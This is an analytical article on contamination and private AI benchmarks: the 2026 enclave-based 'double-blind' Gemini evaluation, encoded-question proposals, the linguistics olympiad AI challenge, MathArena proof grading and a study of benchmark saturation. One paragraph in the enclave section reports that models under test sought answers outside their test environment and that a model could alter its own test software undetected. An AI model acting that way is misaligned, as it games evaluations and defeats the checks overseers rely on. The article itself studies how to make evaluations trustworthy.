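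Once a problem is solved, its solution can leak into training data. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Epoch plans to handle this by date, so for later models it can drop the problems solved before their training data ended and compare all models on the rest. Dropping all 17 would shrink the test to 51 problems, about as many as in the set Epoch once planned to hold back from OpenAI.

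Some attempts may also have failed because the model couldn't finish writing its proof in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem earlier in 2026, its proof took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean. A model could find such a proof and still reach its spending limit before finishing the Lean version. Epoch's results page links to transcripts only for successful attempts, so readers can't check the failed ones for this.

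## The 2026 double-blind pilot: hiding the test from the company that runs the model

To keep FrontierMath's problems off AI companies' servers, Epoch AI would need the models' weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne call the problem of protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy" in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025).

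Companies let some evaluators work directly with a model's weights, for example to study its internal activity. But *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a leading model's unencrypted weights just to keep a benchmark secret.

On August 27, 2026, Google DeepMind and four partners announced a pilot that placed the model and the test on a computer meant to hide each from the other's owner. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first test of its kind on a company's own advanced model.

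### What the partners tested

The pilot consisted of two evaluations of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that Google released in 2025. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI systems, ran one of them with unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the other with its own prompts, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined is the non-profit that makes PySyft, the software that coordinated both evaluations.

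AVERI's prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety test for chatbots, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The Singapore institute's prompts were designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore. Both sets tested safety rather than reasoning, but leaks can distort safety scores too. A developer that had seen the prompts could train its model to refuse those exact requests, which would make the model look safer than it was.

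The technology predated the 2026 pilot, but in the pilot both sides had real secrets to protect. In 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute had tried an earlier version with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public biology dataset. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, had also presented a prototype for running benchmarks on protected hardware.

### How a computer proves what it is running

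The pilot used a secure enclave, a protected environment whose chip encrypts everything in its memory. Google calls its version Confidential Space. The chip creates a new encryption key when the enclave starts and destroys it when the enclave stops. The cloud company that owns the machine should therefore see only scrambled data if it inspects the memory.

Encryption doesn't stop a program inside the enclave from copying the prompts and sending them out, so the evaluator needs to know which program is running before sending anything. Remote attestation provides cryptographic proof of that. The chip's maker burns a secret number into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from it. The maker also publishes certificates that let anyone check the signatures. As the machine starts, it takes a fingerprint of each layer of software before running it, and the chip signs the list of fingerprints.

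Suppose the two sides have agreed on a program with the fingerprint 7F3A (real ones are much longer). If Google adds a line that saves every prompt, the fingerprint changes to, say, C912. The evaluator sees the mismatch and doesn't send the prompts. Each request for proof contains a new random number that the signed reply must include, so nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.

The fingerprint is useful only if the evaluator knows what the program with that fingerprint does. Ideally, the source code is public and anyone who builds it gets an identical program with the same fingerprint. The graphics processor that runs the model needs checking too. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Hazy Research, describes a private chat system in which the main processor and the graphics processor must both prove that they are genuine and running in their protected modes.

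Each side may want to hide its code as well as its data. Trask and colleagues start from a classic puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. The millionaires can read a short program that compares two numbers, agree to it, and run it in an enclave. Google, however, doesn't want an evaluator to read all the code that runs Gemini. Trask and colleagues propose letting each side black out parts of its code, provided those parts use only operations from an approved list. The list would include adding two tables of numbers but not opening a network connection. A program called syft-restrict checks the hidden parts against the list, so a reviewer can approve code without reading all of it.

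A complete evaluation has seven steps:

1. The company gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers its prompts and any grading code.
2. One side starts the enclave and pays for it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
3. Both sides request the signed fingerprints and check them.
4. If they need to fit their code together, they exchange dummy versions of the model and the test.
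5. Both sides upload their real code and data through encrypted connections.
6. Each side reviews the other's code, apart from the blacked-out parts, and approves it.
7. The enclave runs the test and sends the result to whichever side the two have agreed should receive it.

### Results and cost

The general design releases only summary scores, but in AVERI's run the enclave released Gemini's encrypted responses, which AVERI's staff decrypted and graded. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with written findings and some small-scale figures, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The partners published no score. Trask and colleagues don't say how many prompts AVERI used, and they give AILuminate's version as 1.0 in one place and 1.4 in another.

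The pilot is therefore evidence that two organisations can complete the procedure, but it doesn't show whether secrecy changed the result. AVERI could investigate that by comparing Gemini's results on the reserve prompts with those on similar AILuminate prompts that companies' servers had already received. Scale made the same comparison with GSM8K and its private copy.

A reasoning test with short answers would suit the method better than a safety test, because a program inside the enclave could grade the answers, and the questions and the model's working would never have to leave. The chip could also sign the score together with fingerprints of the questions and the grading program. An outsider could then confirm that a published score came from a particular hidden test, which isn't possible with ordinary private benchmarks.

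Trask and colleagues estimate the extra computing at under 5%, but that figure comes from NVIDIA's 2023 measurements of its own chips, not from the pilot. They found that staff time for legal agreements and code review was the greater burden, but they don't quantify it. AVERI took no payment for the work, according to its director, Miles Brundage. It refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's.

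The pilot's model fitted on a single graphics processor. Larger models need many processors with encrypted connections between them, which Trask and colleagues have not yet tried.

### What AVERI still had to trust

An enclave reduces the number of things an evaluator has to take on trust, but several remained in this pilot.

| What AVERI had to trust | What could go wrong | Available check |
|---|---|---|
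| The chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA | Someone with a leaked signing key could fake the proof | The makers' certificates |
| Google as cloud operator | Its verification service could approve the wrong software | Published fingerprints, though outsiders can't rebuild the system to confirm them |
| Google's code for running Gemini | Hidden code could copy the prompts | Partial review |
| Google's choice of model | The public might be using a different version | None reported |

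Trask and colleagues argue that a cloud operator could break an enclave's protection only by colluding with the chip maker. That is reassuring when the operator has no stake in the test, but here Google ran the cloud, owned the model and verified the attestation. Using another company's cloud would be safer, though Google might be reluctant to send Gemini's weights to a competitor's machines. The 2024 trial ran on Microsoft's cloud.

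The unreviewed code is a more serious weakness, because it handles the prompts after the enclave has decrypted them. Google would have had to rewrite much of Gemini's software to use only open-source components, which the partners decided was too much work for a pilot. AVERI therefore went ahead knowing that it couldn't inspect all the code or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved operations. Google's model server communicated with the other software through connections inside the machine, which makes an accidental leak less likely. The pilot probably gave good protection against prompts ending up in an ordinary server log and later in training data, but it gave much weaker protection against a company determined to steal them.

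Attestation also can't show that the public service uses the same weights that were tested. With o3, it used different ones. *AViD Workshop 2026*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that proving which version of a model is running appears feasible with current methods. In the meantime, an evaluator could send some non-secret prompts to both the enclave and the public service and compare the responses. A large difference would be a warning sign, though filters or instructions that the company adds to the public version might also cause one.

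AI companies and evaluators reported in 2026 that models under test had sought answers outside the test environment. An enclave without internet access would make this harder and would also prevent search-time contamination. Trask and colleagues speculate that it could also catch a model that altered its own test software, because the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. But attestation fingerprints the software as it loads, and they warn that an administrator who logged in later could still change the code. A model that altered a running program might escape detection in the same way.

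### Is "double-blind" the right name?

"Blind" in the pilot's name means only that Google couldn't see the prompts and AVERI couldn't see the weights. In a double-blind drug trial, neither the patients nor the doctors know who is getting the drug, so their expectations can't influence the results. The pilot had no such control. AVERI's staff presumably knew they were grading Gemini, and this could have affected their verdicts on borderline responses. They could have avoided the problem by mixing Gemini's responses with those of other models and hiding the names.

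Google's own unreviewed code handled the prompts and its own service verified the enclave, so a sceptic could say that Google was not fully blind even in that sense. But nobody promised a system that needs no trust. AVERI's Carly Tryens describes the method as a middle ground between sharing everything and sharing nothing, according to MINT Research. It is also a clear improvement on an ordinary test, in which Google's servers receive every prompt in readable form. "Mutually confidential" would be a more accurate name than "double-blind", and it wouldn't suggest that the pilot had controlled for bias in the grading.

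### Private questions, public design

Even a perfect enclave wouldn't let outsiders judge whether the questions are good. To address this, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content private and publishing its design. AILuminate already partly does this. MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI* says leading AI companies, academics and civil society helped develop it. Working groups defined the hazards and what counts as a violation, and outside suppliers wrote the prompts under confidentiality agreements.

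Besides the SAT, Truong and colleagues point to the face recognition tests run by NIST, a US government standards agency. Companies submit their software, and NIST tests it on photographs that it keeps secret, often even after the evaluation ends. NIST publishes detailed results, including how often each system wrongly matches two people and whether its errors vary between demographic groups. NIST has no commercial interest in which company does best. Truong and colleagues still rate the tests' design as only moderately open, because outsiders can't see all the details of the tasks.

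NIST's tests are an imperfect precedent because the companies hand over their software, and leading AI companies are usually unwilling to hand over their models. An enclave could make a similar arrangement acceptable to them.

The comparison with the SAT has a different weakness, because students forget most of the questions but companies' servers can store them all. Even so, forgetting gives the SAT only limited protection. If each student remembered three of 100 questions, chosen at random, 100 students who pooled their memories would recover about 95 of the questions. A long-running exam therefore needs a steady supply of new questions, and so does a private benchmark that evaluators run on companies' servers. In an enclave that works as intended, no data from the test remains after the machine shuts down, whereas students still remember a few questions.

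The College Board has also studied how well SAT scores predict university grades. A private coding benchmark would need a similar study even if it published a description of its questions. The study could measure how often software maintainers accept repairs from models with different scores.

Publishing the design also makes the test easier to prepare for. A developer with a detailed specification could write similar practice questions, and such practice raised Olmo 3's score on MuSR questions it hadn't trained on. One possible defence comes from an economic model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), which Truong and colleagues summarise. The organiser announces two ways of weighting the parts of a test and says it will choose between them at random. This gives developers a reason to work on every part instead of concentrating on whichever is easiest to improve. Under certain assumptions,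 including that developers dislike risk, this works better than any fully transparent scheme.

A public design wouldn't reveal faulty questions like FrontierMath's, either. An independent auditor would still have to check them. The auditor could send a program into an enclave to check the questions and release only the number of suspected errors. The benchmark's owner wouldn't have to show the auditor any questions, though someone would still need to confirm the errors.

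### Publishing questions in a form models can't learn from

In May 2026, Al-Lawati and colleagues proposed another approach, in which benchmark builders publish their questions in a form that a model can answer but can't usefully train on. As a language model reads a question, it converts each piece of text into lists of numbers and stores some of them in a cache, which it uses while writing its answer. The builders would publish this cache instead of the question, along with the numbers the model needs to begin its reply, so a model could start answering as if it had just read the question. Ordinary training wouldn't work because it requires the original text. The correct answers would be public, but on their own they wouldn't reveal the questions.

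Each model uses different internal numbers, so one model can't directly use a cache from another. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest encoding the questions with a widely used model and translating the cache for each model under test. They cite experiments in which researchers connected parts of different models with little loss of performance, but they report no test of their own. Translation errors could lower a model's score for reasons unrelated to its ability. Translation also requires access to the model's internals, so a commercial model's company would have to run the test itself or give an evaluator that access.

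The files would be large but manageable. For the older model Llama 2 7B, a thousand questions of about 100 tokens each would take up 50 gigabytes, or around 350 megabytes with heavy compression.

It is less clear that the questions would stay hidden. Other researchers have reconstructed text from such caches, although their attacks work much less well on the designs many newer models use. A model can also continue from a cache with any text added to it, so someone could try the simpler attack of adding "repeat the question" and perhaps get most of the wording back. Al-Lawati and colleagues suggest scrambling the caches or adding noise to make reconstruction harder, but stronger protection could also make the questions harder to answer.

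The claim that models can't learn from the caches is also too strong. A developer could leave the published numbers unchanged and train a model to produce the correct answer whenever it starts from them. This probably wouldn't improve the model's general ability, so the caches would still be "unlearnable" as Al-Lawati and colleagues define the term, but it would raise the benchmark score. The format would mainly prevent accidental contamination, because companies that collect web text wouldn't pick up readable questions.

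People couldn't read the encoded questions either, so Al-Lawati and colleagues propose releasing some in plain text and checking that models score about the same on both versions. Those checks would test whether the encoding worked, but not whether the answers to the questions still hidden were correct. The method also works only for models built on the Transformer, the design behind most current language models. It is poorly suited to long conversations and to games like those in ARC-AGI-3, where the model's actions affect what it sees next.

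## The 2026 linguistics olympiad: puzzles secret only until the test

Enclaves and encoded questions can keep a test usable for years. A test used only once needs much less protection. For a school olympiad, for example, a committee writes new problems, keeps them secret until the contest, and publishes them afterwards with solutions.

The International Linguistics Olympiad (IOL) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students. In July 2026, 255 contestants from 46 countries competed in Bucharest, and language models attempted the same five problems. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) reports the models' results, including marks from the olympiad's own jury.

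### What a linguistics problem looks like

This invented problem is far easier than a real one:

| Invented language | English |
|---|---|
| tel kamo | the bird sings |
| tel kakamo | the birds sing |
| telun sipa | the child sang |
| mor sisipa | the children sleep |

The task is to translate "the birds slept". The verb comes first, "-un" marks the past, and repeating a noun's first syllable makes it plural, so the answer is "morun kakamo". At the olympiad, contestants also have to state the rules. A marking scheme for this problem might give one point for the translation and one for each of the three rules. A solver who wrote "morun kamo" but correctly explained the verb's position and ending would get two points out of four.

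The problems require no knowledge of the languages they use, and the committee chooses languages that few outsiders know. One 2026 problem was about colour words in Yélî Dnye, the language of Rossel Island in Papua New Guinea. Another was about family terms in Sakurabiat, which has about 13 speakers.

### Who could see the problems

The challenge began with a month-long open competition that closed on July 26, the day the olympiad started. Members of the olympiad's jury and problem committee uploaded the problems to a private dataset, and neither the competitors nor the other organisers saw them. Teams submitted a model and a script, which ran without internet access on one modest graphics processor for at most 30 minutes. The organisers received 731 submissions from 46 teams.

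The five problems were divided into 14 tasks. Teams could submit ten times a day and saw their scores on eight of the tasks, while the other six stayed hidden until the end. The final ranking used both groups, so adaptive overfitting to the eight visible tasks could still have helped a team. Chance also affected the ranking, since the entries in first and fifth place ran the same script, apart from some blank spaces, but scored 19.8 and 16.7 out of 100.

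Sánchez and colleagues also ran larger models without these limits. They report running 15, but their results list 18. Many of these models ran on outside companies' servers, so the problems were semi-private at best. Like ARC Prize, the organisers left out Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the prompts. The jury graded the answers in the week after the olympiad, too soon for a company to have trained a model on the published problems.

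The problems were new, but all five languages have Wikipedia articles, some of which describe their grammar. To see whether prior knowledge of the languages helped, Sánchez and colleagues removed each language's name and background from the problems and retested seven models. Average scores clearly fell only for Yélî Dnye, by 5.8 points, and that name is itself a clue because "dnye" means "language". A model might still recognise a language from its words, so this doesn't rule out some help from prior knowledge.

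### What the jury found

Each problem was worth 20 points, which the jury had divided between answers and rules before the olympiad. At least two jurors marked every solution and settled their differences by discussion. They knew they were grading AI systems but not which model had written each solution.

The organisers also computed an automatic score from the answers alone. It combines the proportion of answers that exactly match the key with a measure of how many letter sequences the answers and the key have in common. The jury graded five systems.

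| System | Jury score | Automatic score | Level among contestants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.5 | 75.1 | Gold (70.0 or more) |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 60.5 | 56.4 | Silver (58.4 or more) |
| Best answers from four mid-size open models | 20.3 | 33.5 | Below honourable mention (35.3) |
| Competition winner | 5.9 | 19.8 | Bottom 5% |
| Eleventh in the competition | 2.5 | 14.6 | Bottom 5% |

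Claude's score would have placed it fourth. The jury awarded 14 gold medals, according to the International Linguistics Olympiad's *Bucharest 2026*. The third row overstates what the open models can do, because the organisers used the answer key to pick the best of the four answers to each task.

The two methods ranked the systems in the same order, but the scores were so far apart that this is little evidence the methods would agree on closely matched systems. Weak systems scored much lower with the jury because their explanations received almost no points and because the automatic score gives credit for near misses. The methods also weight the problems differently. Sakurabiat contributed 23.2 points to Claude's automatic score, while the jury could give at most 20 for it. The gaps between the columns therefore don't isolate the effect of grading explanations.

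The automatic scores also depended on how the organisers extracted the answers. Claude's score was 61.0 until they added rules to fix formatting faults such as stray item labels. The same rules raised Gemini's score from 49.6 to 56.4, putting it ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol, which stayed at 52.2. Gemini's work therefore went to the jury instead of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Jurors noticed that the models tended to reason task by task, while students built one compact analysis of the whole problem. On Yélî Dnye, Gemini first claimed that the language forms words for objects by doubling colour words. In a later task specifically about how colour words are formed, it switched to the correct account, that some colour words are formed by doubling. The models worked this way partly because the organisers had prompted them to explain each task separately.

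The leading models also missed broad patterns. None identified the "-a-" that appears in Komnzo verbs for the more distant past, although some students found patterns of this kind. Gemini divided another Komnzo verb in the wrong place and invented a sound change to make its analysis fit. Some explanations gave an example sentence where the marking scheme required a rule. The weaker systems made up words and sounds, or wrote that a verb "typically" follows the subject when it always does.

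An answer key would have missed most of these faults. Readers can also check the jury's judgments, because Sánchez and colleagues have released its evaluations along with the models' outputs. Outsiders can't check FrontierMath this way, because most of its questions have to stay private. The olympiad's questions had to stay secret only until the contest, and the committee already had a strong reason to guard them, since a leak would have spoiled the contest for the students. However, the 2026 problems can't provide a clean test of models trained after their release.

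### Grading fresh mathematics proofs

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, applies the same idea to mathematics by testing models on competitions soon after they take place. But contest problems aren't always entirely new. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found problems online that were similar to eight of the 30 in AIME 2025, mostly easy ones.

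Some of the competitions require full proofs, which experts have to read. To grade solutions to the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (*Proof or Bluff?*, 2025) recruited four people who had been in a national olympiad team or reached the final stage of selection for one. They wrote a marking scheme for each problem, and two of them graded each solution. Unlike PuzzleWorld's automatic judge, they could award points for a sound approach that the scheme didn't cover.

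| Contest | Who graded the proofs | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| USAMO, March 2025 | MathArena's experts | DeepSeek-R1 (May version), 30% |
| International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | MathArena's experts | GPT-5, 38% |
| Putnam, December 2025 | The official jury | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with extra software, 86% |
| USAMO, March 2026 | Three language models, then human reviewers | GPT-5.5, 98% |

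The last two results come from *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena's later report. Differences in difficulty or grading can't explain such a large rise, but the figures are not strictly comparable. DeepSeek-R1's May version and GPT-5.5 came out after the contests they were tested on. The best model already available in March 2025 was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 25%. For each problem at the international olympiad, GPT-5 generated 32 proofs and submitted the one it judged best. One grader who read some of the raw proofs estimated that scores would have been below 10% without this selection.

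The change in grading is just as important. In 2025, o3-mini gave its own USAMO proofs 19.5 points out of 42, while the experts gave them 0.9. In 2026, GPT-5.4's grades were within a percentage point of the final grade for each of the three models whose grades *Beyond Benchmarks* compares. Gemini 3.1 Pro was still too lenient, giving Claude Opus 4.6 66% when the final grade was 47%. The human reviewers started from the models' grades, so some of the agreement may come from reviewers leaving doubtful grades unchanged. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) write in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* that checking such proofs still relies mainly on experts, which is expensive at scale.

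Experts also make mistakes. In *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) had 13 judges mark 5,062 proofs as correct or incorrect. Two judges marking the same proof agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies that each was wrong about 5% of the time if their errors were independent.

In their work, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about equally on 112 problems with definite final answers when only those answers were checked. The judges then read the solutions behind the correct answers. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by only 8%, but o3's by almost 30%.

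A model can also reason correctly and still give a wrong final answer. One USAMO problem asks which whole numbers satisfy a condition. The model QwQ correctly worked out that all even numbers do, but gave its final answer as just "2", apparently because it had learned in training to end with a single boxed number. It would get no credit if graded against an answer key, though an expert reading the solution can see how far it got.

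### Comparing one year's scores with the next

An olympiad gives researchers only a handful of new problems a year. *Beyond Benchmarks* warns that its proof contests are too small to compare models reliably and can only show the field's overall progress. Because the problems vary in difficulty, measuring even that progress requires a way to link scores from different years.

Suppose researchers keep an old model unchanged and run it on both years' problems.

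| | Last year's set | This year's set |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | 40% |
| New model | – | 55% |

The best score has risen from 50% to 55%. But the old model hasn't changed, and its score fell from 50% to 40%, which suggests that this year's set is about 10 points harder. On last year's scale, the new model would score about 65%, a gain of about 15 points rather than 5.

Adding points is an approximation, and it fails near the top, where 95% would become 105%. A better method adjusts the odds of solving a problem. The old model's odds fell from 1 to 0.67, so the new model's odds of 1.22 this year correspond to 1.83 last year, or 64.7%. Both methods assume that the increase in difficulty is the same for both models.

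The 15-point gain is also the difference between the two models' scores on this year's set, but it still has a wide margin of error. With 100 questions, the margin would be about 14 points if the models' successes were unrelated. It would be narrower if they tended to solve the same questions, but much wider with only five or six problems. Repeating the comparison with a new pair of models adds a new error every year.

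Last year's questions are now public, so the new model may have trained on them. The old model can be tested on both sets because its training ended before either appeared. However, companies withdraw old commercial models from their servers, and those models can then no longer be tested. Anyone who has saved an open model's weights can rerun it indefinitely.

Organisers who can't rerun an old model could put some of the same questions in both years' tests. If the old model solved 50% of the shared questions last year and the new one solves 65% this year, the gain is again 15 points. This works only if the shared questions stay secret, so a contest that publishes all its problems can't use it. If the new model had memorised the answers to a fifth of the shared questions, it would score about 72%, and the gain would look like 22 points.

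Human contestants' results can also link different tests. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 with those of people at the same rank in each year. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 contest than expected from the human results, which suggests contamination. AIME 2025 was in effect a mirror set for AIME 2024, with contestants' results used to correct for difficulty. Epoch AI uses a scale of human difficulty to compare problems from different contests.

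These methods assume that the same things are difficult for people and models, which is only partly true. At the linguistics olympiad, the parts that were hard for students tended to be hard for models too, with a correlation of 0.57. But the Komnzo puzzle was easier for the models than for the students, and the Iquito puzzle was harder.

MathArena also links scores statistically, using item response theory to estimate each model's ability and each test's difficulty from the existing scores, then using those estimates to fill in the missing ones. With the missing scores filled in, the best average across its current benchmarks rose from 45% in May 2025 to 84% a year later. The method still requires some models to have taken more than one test, because otherwise low scores could mean either a harder test or weaker models.

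The organisers could run some of this year's models on the 2027 linguistics olympiad to compare the difficulty of the two years' problems. The competition entries would be poor choices for this, because a system that scores 2.5 out of 100 can barely score lower if the problems get harder. Claude Opus 4.8 would be more useful if Anthropic still offers it. Kimi K2.6, an open model with an automatic score of 45.2, is a safer choice because the organisers can keep a copy of its weights.

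## Sixty benchmarks compared: does secrecy make a test last longer?

Each private test described so far has its own history, so it is hard to tell how much secrecy helped. Another approach is to compare many benchmarks and see whether the private ones stay useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) compared 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They found that nearly half no longer separated the best models well, and that private test sets did no better than public ones.

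The study examined saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models because their scores cluster near its ceiling. Contamination can cause this, but so can real mastery of the task, in which case the test has served its purpose. For example, the top models had similar scores on Scale AI's private copy of GSM8K while most of its questions were still unpublished, because the models had become good at school arithmetic. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, a paper on reasoning tests, attributes saturation both to better models and to the likely presence of test questions in their training data.

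### Choosing and labelling the benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found 190 benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI developers released between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports, used only text, and had clear scoring rules and a reasonably current leaderboard. They added others to fill gaps, such as a shortage of multilingual tests. The final 60 include GSM8K, GPQA, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI. They ranged in age from one month to more than nine years, and in size from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand.

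A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, languages, question format, method of construction and known faults, and whether its questions and answers were public. They also recorded the scores of the top five models. A second person reviewed every entry.

The five-report rule favours tests that developers kept using, so tests that saturated quickly and fell out of use are probably missing. The rule may also explain why so few private tests qualified, since a developer can't run one without its owner's involvement.

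### Calculating the saturation index

The index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in their scores. For example, those models might score 90% and 86% on a test of 1,000 questions.

1. The gap is 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04.
2. The "effective" number of questions is 1,000 to the power 0.5, or about 31.6.
3. The standard error of the gap is √(0.90 × 0.10 / 31.6 + 0.86 × 0.14 / 31.6), or about 0.082.
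4. The ratio *R* is the gap divided by its standard error: 0.04 / 0.082, or about 0.49.
5. The index is exp(−*R*²), or about 0.79.

An index near 1 means the top scores are very close together relative to the uncertainty. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark's saturation very low if the index is below 0.01, low up to 0.3, moderate up to 0.7, high up to 0.9, and very high from 0.9 upward. Twenty-nine of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation.

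Step 2 is unusual because the ordinary formula for a standard error uses all 1,000 questions. That would make *R* about 2.76 and the index about 0.0005, so the same two scores would count as very low saturation instead of high. Akhtar and colleagues shrink the number of questions because otherwise a few enormous benchmarks would have tiny standard errors and look unsaturated almost regardless of their scores. The concern is reasonable, but the power of 0.5 is a compromise with no particular statistical justification.

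The choice makes a large difference to the paper's own examples.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap in points | Published index | Index with full size (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

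Akhtar and colleagues tested this for all 60 benchmarks. Using the full size left the ranking from least to most saturated much the same (correlation 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) stayed in the same category. Even comparing the best model with the third-best instead of the fifth-best moved about half of them to another category. The study is therefore a fair guide to which benchmarks are more saturated than others, but its finding that nearly half are highly saturated depends heavily on how the index is defined.

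Using the full size wouldn't fix the categories either. The best and fifth-best scores are the extremes of a group, so luck alone will produce a gap between them. If five equally good models took a test and their errors were unrelated, the gap would average about 1.6 ordinary standard errors. The full-size index would then be about 0.07, which counts as low saturation even though the models are equally good. In the worked example, luck would produce a gap of 4 points or more about one time in twenty. A gap that large is modest evidence of a real difference, and neither "high" nor "very low" describes that well.

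### Clustering below the ceiling, and leaks that spread scores out

The paper's definition of a saturated benchmark also requires scores near the benchmark's ceiling. If the top models cluster well below it, Akhtar and colleagues call the benchmark stagnated, because better models may later get clearly different scores. But the index can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, since it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, for example, has an index of 0.99 although its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and Reuel (2026), in conference slides also titled *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, give the first version of ARC-AGI as an example of stagnation that a breakthrough can end.

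The index is also a poor detector of contamination. If every leading model has seen the answers, their scores will probably converge and the index will rise. But if only the best model in the worked example has seen some of them, and its score rises from 90% to 95%, the index falls from 0.79 to 0.22 and the benchmark looks healthier. If private test sets prevent leaks of this kind, they could have a higher index than public ones.

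### Age, size and who wrote the questions

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that a benchmark's age and size predict saturation best, but their evidence on age is weaker than that suggests. Of the benchmarks released within the previous two years, 42.9% were highly saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, and the average index rose from 0.51 to 0.60. They acknowledge that this trend is modest and not statistically significant.

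They also fitted a regression to predict the index from all the main labels together. It accounted for 88% of the variation, and age and size had the most consistent effects. However, a regression with this many predictors can fit 60 cases closely and still predict new ones poorly.

Akhtar and colleagues suggest that benchmarks saturate with age because developers repeatedly tune their models to a fixed target, though they say the study can't identify the cause. A simpler possible explanation is that the older tests were written for much weaker models. The team recorded the best score at each benchmark's release, a rough measure of its initial difficulty, but didn't use it as a predictor in the regression.

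The effect of test size is partly built into the index, because the number of questions is in the formula. If the top scores stay at 90% and 86%, the index is 0.93 for a test of 100 questions, 0.79 for 1,000 and 0.47 for 10,000. The advice to write larger tests is sound, because more questions make small differences easier to detect, but this follows from ordinary statistics and the study adds little evidence for it.

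Several other apparent effects shrank once the team took the benchmarks' age into account. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with known faults were more saturated, but they were older, so people had had more time to find the faults. Whether models chose from a list of answers or wrote their own made no clear difference.

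The exception was who wrote the questions. In the conference version of the paper, Akhtar and colleagues counted 24 benchmarks written by experts and 18 by crowdworkers, and found less saturation among the expert-written ones at similar ages. Experts can write harder questions, so difficulty may also explain this difference.

### Only four private benchmarks

The current version of the paper classifies 56 benchmarks as public and four as private. The two groups had similar index values, and Akhtar and colleagues rejected the hypothesis that public benchmarks saturate faster. Four private benchmarks are far too few to support that conclusion.

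With only four private benchmarks among the 60, counting highly saturated benchmarks couldn't have shown a statistically significant benefit from secrecy. The best possible result for secrecy would have been that all 29 highly saturated benchmarks were public. But even if privacy made no difference, there would be a 6.5% chance that four benchmarks picked at random from the 60 included none of those 29, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

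Comparing the index values themselves is more sensitive, but still not sensitive enough. Judging from the published counts, the values have a standard deviation of roughly 0.35, so the difference between the two groups' averages would have a margin of error of about 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if private benchmarks were generally much less saturated than public ones, a study of this size could easily miss the difference.

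The conference version counted eight private benchmarks and reached the same conclusion. With eight, the result would have been statistically significant if no private test had saturated, but a single saturated one would have put it in doubt. The change from eight to four also suggests that it is hard to label benchmarks as simply public or private. ARC-AGI has public, semi-private and private tasks, and most of FrontierMath was hidden from every developer except OpenAI.

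A larger study would help only if it included many more private benchmarks, and even then the private and public groups might not be comparable. Builders may be more likely to keep a test private if its questions are hard and expensive to write. Such a test would probably saturate slowly even if it were public, which would make secrecy look more useful than it is. But tests with expensive questions also tend to be short, and short tests get a higher index for the same scores, which would make secrecy look less useful. These two biases might not cancel out.

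In the slides, Akhtar and Reuel go further and list the protective effect of private test sets as a myth. They say secrecy stops helping once people know what kind of questions a test contains. That is plausible, since practising on similar questions can raise scores on hidden ones, as it did on MuSR. But the study didn't measure how much developers knew about each private test. The paper more cautiously advises builders not to rely on secrecy alone to keep a test useful in the long term, and that advice is better supported.

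### What the study says about progress in reasoning

Individual cases are better evidence that private tests can saturate. Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI as an expert-written benchmark that had remained unsaturated despite years of exposure. By late 2026, the three leading models had tied on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2 they scored between 91.3% and 95.8%, which gives an index of about 0.83 if the lowest of these scores is used in place of the fifth-best model's. Leaks probably don't fully explain these results, because the best offline competition entry scored about as high on the private tasks.

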